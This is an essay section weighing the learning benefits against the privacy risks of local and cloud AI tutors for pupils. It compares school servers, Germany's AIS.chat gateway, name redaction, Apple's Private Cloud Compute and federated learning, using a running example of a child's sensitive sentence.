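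In richer countries, local tutors could widen the gap between pupils in the same class. A cloud tutor gives the same answer on a $200 phone as on a $1,000 one, because the model runs on a server. With a local tutor, a child with a new laptop gets a model that can follow her reasoning, while a classmate with a 4 GB Chromebook gets one that often can't answer the question. A school can prevent this by buying everyone the same device and choosing a tutor that runs well on it, but pupils who do homework on family devices would still have unequal tutors.

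Guo and colleagues compare the $245 cost of a laptop and its electricity over five years with $1,200 for a cloud subscription at $20 a month. That comparison overstates the savings from a local tutor, since many pupils use free versions of cloud chatbots. Families then have to pay extra for privacy by buying hardware, and those with the least money are the most likely to accept the free service that collects their children's words.

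Buying hardware may also fail to improve learning. In a randomised trial in 318 rural Peruvian schools, the One Laptop per Child programme, which gave schoolchildren cheap laptops, raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, but after fifteen months maths and language scores had not measurably changed. Guo and colleagues conclude that the laptops lacked software able to teach, which small language models now supply. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, and the results could equally reflect too little training for teachers or too little use in lessons.

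### How much better a cloud tutor would have to be

A school deciding whether to send pupils' data to a company should compare the cloud tutor with the best program it could run locally, which need not be a language model. Pupils using Khanmigo gained about as much as pupils gain from Khan Academy's ordinary exercises, and programs such as Kolibri already provide practice exercises offline. A gain of 0.07 standard deviations over no tutor moves an average pupil past about three in every 100 pupils. If offline exercises produce the same gain, sending the data to a company adds no learning benefit.

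If a cloud tutor raises results by 0.33 standard deviations, as Medly's trial suggests, and a local one by half that, a pupil using the cloud tutor would gain an extra six or seven places in a ranking of 100. For a pupil who is failing maths and has no other help, that gain could justify sending her answers, under a code instead of her name, to a company that deletes them the same day. It is a much weaker reason to let several companies keep a year of her conversations, including the sentence about her mother in hospital. People who care about privacy sometimes forget that poor teaching also harms children, and that failing an exam at 16 can limit someone's choices for as long as a leaked record can.

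No fixed threshold fits every pupil, but the burden of proof should fall on those who want to send the data, because they can measure the benefit in advance but not the harm. They could measure it by giving some classes the local tutor and others the cloud one, then setting them all the same exam. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 pupils in each group if researchers assigned pupils individually. Assigning whole classes takes several times as many, because pupils in the same class tend to resemble one another, though adjusting for earlier test scores reduces the number. A large district or an education ministry can run a trial of this size, but a single school can't.

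The district should also judge the results, since the company has a product to sell and few parents can assess a trial. Each family should decide whether a measured gain is worth exposing their child's data, and the pupil should have more say as she gets older. They only have a real choice if the local tutor teaches nearly as well as the cloud one. A district that wants families to be free to refuse the cloud tutor therefore has to pay for devices that can run a decent local one.

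## School servers, state gateways and encrypted clouds

The cheapest school devices can't run a good tutor, and an ordinary cloud tutor sends a child's words to several companies. Some designs lie in between. The table shows how five of them handle one sentence: "My dad is the mayor and he hit me." The sentence contains no name, but anyone who knows the town can identify the child's family.

| Design | What leaves the pupil's device | Who could read the sentence | What the design hides |
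|---|---|---|---|
| A server in the school | The whole sentence | The people who manage the server | The sentence, from outside companies |
| A public gateway, such as Germany's telli | The whole sentence | The gateway's operator and the company that runs the model | The pupil's name and account, from that company |
| Removing names before sending | The whole sentence, because it has no names to remove | The tutor company and its model provider | Nothing |
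| Sealed cloud hardware, such as Apple's | The whole sentence, encrypted | Nobody, if the hardware and software work as designed | The sentence, from the operator's own staff |
| Federated learning | Changes to a model, calculated from the sentence | Possibly whoever collects the changes | The text, unless someone reconstructs it |

### A server in the school

A school can run a model on one computer and let pupils use it through a browser. A child with a 4 GB Chromebook can then use the same model as a classmate with a new laptop, and no outside company needs to receive their messages. Two research teams have built and measured such systems. Both systems are tools for teachers rather than tutors for pupils, but they raise much the same hardware and privacy questions.

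In *Small Models, Big Support*, Reza, Mazur and colleagues (2025) describe a system they installed at John Abbott College in Montreal. It writes physics lab exercises and marking guides and suggests grades, using models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on a Mac server without high-end graphics cards. Another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave the exercises for five labs marks out of 5. The best local model averaged 3.84 and the cloud model Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.72, though the marks may be biased towards Gemini 2.5 Pro because the judge was also a Gemini model. The gap was widest on completeness, where the local model scored 3.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.0.

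The exercises that received these scores had typically gone through three rounds of prompting. A physics teacher can tell a model what it has left out, but a pupil who is still learning fractions usually can't. A second small model in the system checks whether a request is safe and relevant to physics. It judged both correctly for 41 of 50 test requests, which is not accurate enough to be a child's only protection.

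Reza and colleagues write that all data stay within the college's secure environment. However, teachers reach the server through Microsoft's Azure App Proxy, which decrypts traffic in Microsoft's cloud before passing it on to the college, so messages leave the building even if the files never do. A college can avoid this by allowing access only from its own network, or through an encrypted connection that ends at its own server.

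The second system drafts education plans for children with special needs from interviews between parents and teachers. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (Chen and Ou, 2026) describes how two researchers in Taiwan trained Breeze, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 582 examples. Cloud models wrote invented interviews and drafted the first plans, and two special-education teachers corrected the plans for 25 interviews, 15 of which went into the training set. The cloud companies therefore received no real child's data, and the finished model runs offline. A tutor company could use the same approach to teach a small model about common mistakes in fractions.

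On ten further invented interviews, the trained model's plans were closer to the teachers' versions than the plans from four cloud models were. It scored 0.779 on a measure of similar meaning, up from 0.653 before training. GPT-5.4, the best of the cloud models, scored 0.726. The cloud models had seen no examples, so the test shows how much training can help a small model, but not that the small model is generally better. Plans also score higher on this measure if their wording is similar to the teachers', whether or not they would help the child. Chen and Ou haven't tested the system on real interviews.

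Their system took about four minutes per interview on an RTX 4070, a graphics card with 12 GB of memory that cost $599 when it went on sale in 2023. That is fast enough for a document a teacher needs next week. A tutor writes much shorter replies but has to serve a whole class at once. The card can do this fairly efficiently because it reads each of the model's parameters once and uses it for every conversation. Memory limits how many conversations it can handle. Breeze takes about 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which leaves 8 GB for conversations. Each token of conversation needs about 131,000 bytes, so the card has room for at most eight conversations of 8,000 tokens, or thirty of 2,000.

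A card like this would cost a school of 600 pupils about a dollar per pupil. The rest of the computer costs more, and so does the person who installs security updates and repairs the server when it fails. If pupils need the tutor for homework, the school must also open the server to the internet, where attackers can reach it. A large district can pay staff to manage this, but a village school probably can't.

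For the mayor's child, a school server could be the worst of the five designs. In Germany, the municipality usually provides and maintains a school's computers, so the technician who can read the server's logs may ultimately work for the child's father. A distant company that knows nothing about the town is less of a danger to this child. The school can reduce the risk by not logging the text of conversations and by giving technical staff no access to any chats it keeps.

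### telli, the German states' gateway

telli is a chatbot that Germany's 16 states commissioned for their schools. The states jointly own its operator, the media institute FWU. The chatbot took the name AIS.chat in May 2026, when FWU's permission to use the telli trademark ended, according to FWU's *Neuer Name für den KI-Chatbot* (2026). On 20 May it opened to all public schools in Berlin (FWU's *AIS.chat startet an öffentlichen Schulen in Berlin* (2026) gives the date), and by late August it was available in 12 states.

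Even where a state offers the chatbot, pupils don't necessarily use it. In Berlin a head teacher must first switch it on, and each teacher then decides whether to use it in lessons. In Saxony-Anhalt, which joined at the start of this school year, the terms of use allow only registered teachers to use it.

AIS.chat is a gateway that forwards each message to a model, which another company may be running, without telling that company who wrote it. Each state chooses which models to offer. FWU's *KI-Chatbot für öffentliche Schulen* (2026) names Llama 3.3, GPT-5.5 and, since August, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All run on servers in the EU. *KI Chatbot AIS.chat*, a presentation by Berlin's education ministry (Senatsverwaltung für Bildung, Jugend und Familie), lists the hosts as two German companies, IONOS and T-Systems, and Microsoft Ireland, whose American parent is subject to the CLOUD Act.

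Teachers log in through VIDIS, a service that connects the states' school portals to other software. VIDIS gives each teacher a different pseudonym for each service, so two services can't match their records. VIDIS can also log pupils in with their portal accounts, but Berlin's pupils don't need to log in. They scan a QR code or type in a code from their teacher, and a whole class can share one code. According to Senatsverwaltung für Bildung, Jugend und Familie's *Was genau hat der Senat mit KI-Systemen in unseren Schulen vor?* (2026), the ministry's answer to a question in the state parliament, a pupil's chat is stored only in the browser and disappears when the pupil closes the tab.

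The browser still has to send the text to get an answer. The sentence about the mayor passes through FWU's gateway and, if the state has chosen GPT-5.5, probably reaches a Microsoft server in full. Microsoft receives no name or account with it and may not know the town, but if the lesson is about local government, the pupil may well have named the town earlier. Stiftung Datenschutz (2026), a German data-protection foundation, notes in published slides that the central gateway prevents providers from building profiles of users. The gateway does this by hiding who sent each message, without changing the contents.

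The ministry also told the parliament that telli processes no personal data, which is true only if users never type any. Teachers must complete a short test and confirm that they have trained their pupils, but a child who has just been hit is unlikely to be thinking about the training. The ministry mentions a filter for personal data only as something it might add later.

FWU promises that AIS.chat won't pass data to third parties or use them for training, and says this makes it fundamentally different from commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT. Under the GDPR, a processor such as Microsoft doesn't count as a third party, so Microsoft can handle every message meant for GPT-5.5 without breaking the promise. The real differences are that AIS.chat withholds users' names and that 16 states negotiated its contract together. Both are valuable, but pupils and teachers still have to trust FWU and the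 hosts to keep their word.

Teachers' chats last longer than pupils'. Under FWU's *Nutzungsbedingungen (AIS.chat)*, the terms for Saxony-Anhalt, the servers store saved chats unencrypted, and FWU's administrators and AIS.chat's developers may make spot checks for misuse. The chats are permanently erased when the account is deleted, whereas Berlin sets a limit of 30 days. If a teacher asks the chatbot how to respond to something a pupil wrote, the teacher's copy could therefore outlast the pupil's by months. The terms forbid teachers to enter sensitive personal data, so a careful teacher would have to leave out the details that make the advice useful.

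A gateway can at least show its users which company will handle a message. The University of Bremen's *ChatAI* describes a similar service for universities. It displays a green lock for open models on the computing centre's own servers and a yellow warning for OpenAI's models. The service anonymises chats with the OpenAI models, and Microsoft's servers in the EU then keep them for 30 days. If anonymising means removing only the sender's identity, the sentence about the mayor would stay on those servers for a month.

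AIS.chat is free for teachers, though each has a limited quota. The DigitalPakt, a public programme for school technology, funds it. The states own the source code and could hire another company to run the service, which gives them more bargaining power than a single school has. But the shared codes that protect pupils' privacy also prevent anyone at FWU from finding out which child needs help.

### Removing names before a message is sent

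Software on a pupil's device can search a message for names, addresses and phone numbers before sending it. If the pupil writes "Mr Okafor says I'm lazy", the software sends "PERSON_1 says I'm lazy" and puts the name back when the reply arrives. Only the device has the list that matches placeholders to names. A small model can find and replace these details in well under a second on most laptops.

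Error rates for tutoring chats are scarce, but researchers have measured them on other student writing. In 2024 Shreya Singhal and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania asked GPT-4 to find identifying details in forum posts from nine online courses. It found about 96% of them, but about half of what it flagged was not identifying.

Even rare misses add up over a year, and if the tutor company stores all of a pupil's messages under one code, one missed name can reveal who wrote them all. GPT-4 also runs in the cloud, so a school that used it to redact messages would disclose the names before removing them. The filter therefore has to run on the device or on a server the school trusts, where a smaller model may miss more names.

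Even a perfect name filter would send "My dad is the mayor and he hit me" unchanged. To protect this child, the software must recognise that "mayor" identifies one person and rewrite the sentence, perhaps as "A parent hit me", which the tutor could still respond to properly. Robin Staab's team, which had shown how well models guess personal details from text, tested a method in which one model guesses who the writer is and another rewrites the text until the guesses fail. This protected writers better than a commercial redaction tool.

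A weak model might rewrite the sentence as "I had an argument with a parent", and the tutor would then miss the violence, so a safety filter should check the original on the device first. Rewriting would also ruin an essay about what mayors do. A laptop that can reliably make all these distinctions may be able to run a decent tutor itself, which would leave less reason to send anything.

### Private Cloud Compute

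An ordinary cloud server has to decrypt a message to answer it, so staff with enough access can read or copy it. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, the servers it introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, so that its own staff can't do this. According to Apple's description of the design, a request goes through four steps:

1. The pupil's device receives a signed statement from each available server about exactly what software it is running. The signature depends on a key built into the server's chip.
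2. The device compares the statement with a public log of the software Apple has released, and refuses to use a server that doesn't match.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can decrypt it. It sends the request through a relay that another company runs, which hides the device's IP address from Apple.
4. The server decrypts the request in memory, calculates the answer and deletes both. Staff can't log in to the server remotely, and its logs can contain only a fixed set of technical details.

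The device also proves, without revealing whose it is, that it may use the service. Apple signs a batch of single-use tokens without seeing their contents, like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. When a token comes back with a request, Apple can recognise its signature but can't tell which device received that token.

The server therefore processes the whole sentence about the mayor, but nobody at Apple can look it up or raise an alarm, and a court that asks for it a week later will get nothing. To help this child, the app has to check for danger on the device, as a local tutor does.

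Users still have to trust Apple's chips and trust that its software has no serious flaws. Apple publishes the software that runs on the servers so that researchers can examine it, and offers up to $1 million for finding the worst flaws. This allows far more outside scrutiny than most cloud companies do, but few outsiders can check a chip. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from similar sealed systems built on Intel and AMD processors, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine and didn't attack Apple's servers, but the result is still a reason to take "nobody can read it" to mean that reading the data would be difficult rather than impossible.

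The protection also covers only the request to Apple's model. A tutor app that uses Private Cloud Compute can save the same sentence on its developer's server, where none of these safeguards apply. The pupil needs a recent Apple device and an iCloud account, which has a daily limit on requests. A school that already owns suitable iPads may pay nothing extra, but a school with Chromebooks would have to replace them.

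### Federated learning

Federated learning is a way to improve a model with pupils' data without collecting the data. It doesn't answer pupils' questions, so a tutor that uses it still needs a model on the device or on a server. A central server sends the current model to many devices. Each device trains its copy for a short time on the pupil's own chats and returns only the changes to the model's numbers. The server combines them:

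new model = old model + the sum of (nₖ / n) × Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the change from pupil k's device, nₖ is the number of examples on that device, and n is the total across all devices. A pupil with 200 examples counts twice as much as one with 100.

The changes can reveal the chats. A language model has a table with one row of numbers for each word or word fragment it can read. In models that use this table only for reading, a simple training step on one sentence changes only the rows for the words in that sentence. Whoever receives the changes can therefore see that the pupil's chat contained "dad", "mayor" and "hit", though not in what order.

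Other attacks recover the order too. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues at MIT started with random data and adjusted it until it produced the same changes as the real data, gradually revealing the original images and text. In 2022, Samyak Gupta and colleagues at Princeton recovered sentences from changes a model had calculated from as many as 128 sentences at once. Longer training on each device makes such attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

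Secure aggregation hides each pupil's changes from the server. Suppose one number changes by 3 on Ana's tablet and by 5 on Ben's. The two tablets agree on a random number, such as 7, which Ana's adds and Ben's subtracts. The server receives 10 and −2. It can't work out either child's change from these, but they still add up to 8. This fails if the other participants are fakes controlled by the server's operator, who can subtract their contributions from the total to get Ana's.

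Even an honest total can give a child away, because the finished model may memorise an unusual sentence and repeat it to someone else. Differential privacy limits this. Each device shrinks its changes to a maximum size, and the server or the devices add random noise to the total. The guarantee is that any result S satisfies

P(S with her chats) ≤ e^ε × P(S without her chats) + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 1, almost any result is at most 2.7 times as likely with her chats as without them, so the result is weak evidence about what she wrote. Google has trained word suggestions for its phone keyboard with federated learning and differential privacy. It has millions of phones, which matters because the same amount of noise, averaged over 600,000 devices instead of 600, is a thousand times smaller. One school can't get both strong privacy and a useful model this way.

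Federated learning also requires large uploads and powerful devices. A full update to a 7-billion-parameter model is 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A developer can instead train a small add-on to the model, as Chen and Ou did. Theirs is about 160 MB, so 600 pupils would upload 96 GB in total each round, and there may be hundreds of rounds. Training it required a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, which hardly any pupil's laptop has.

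It is much more practical for the learner model. Bayesian knowledge tracing uses four numbers for each skill, such as how often pupils guess correctly, and a developer can improve them with data from many classrooms. For 300 skills, each tablet would send 1,200 numbers, or about 5 kilobytes. Secure aggregation and noise are still worthwhile, because a pattern of wrong answers can identify a child. But the tablet calculates these numbers only from which exercises the pupil got right, so they include nothing the pupil wrote about the mayor.
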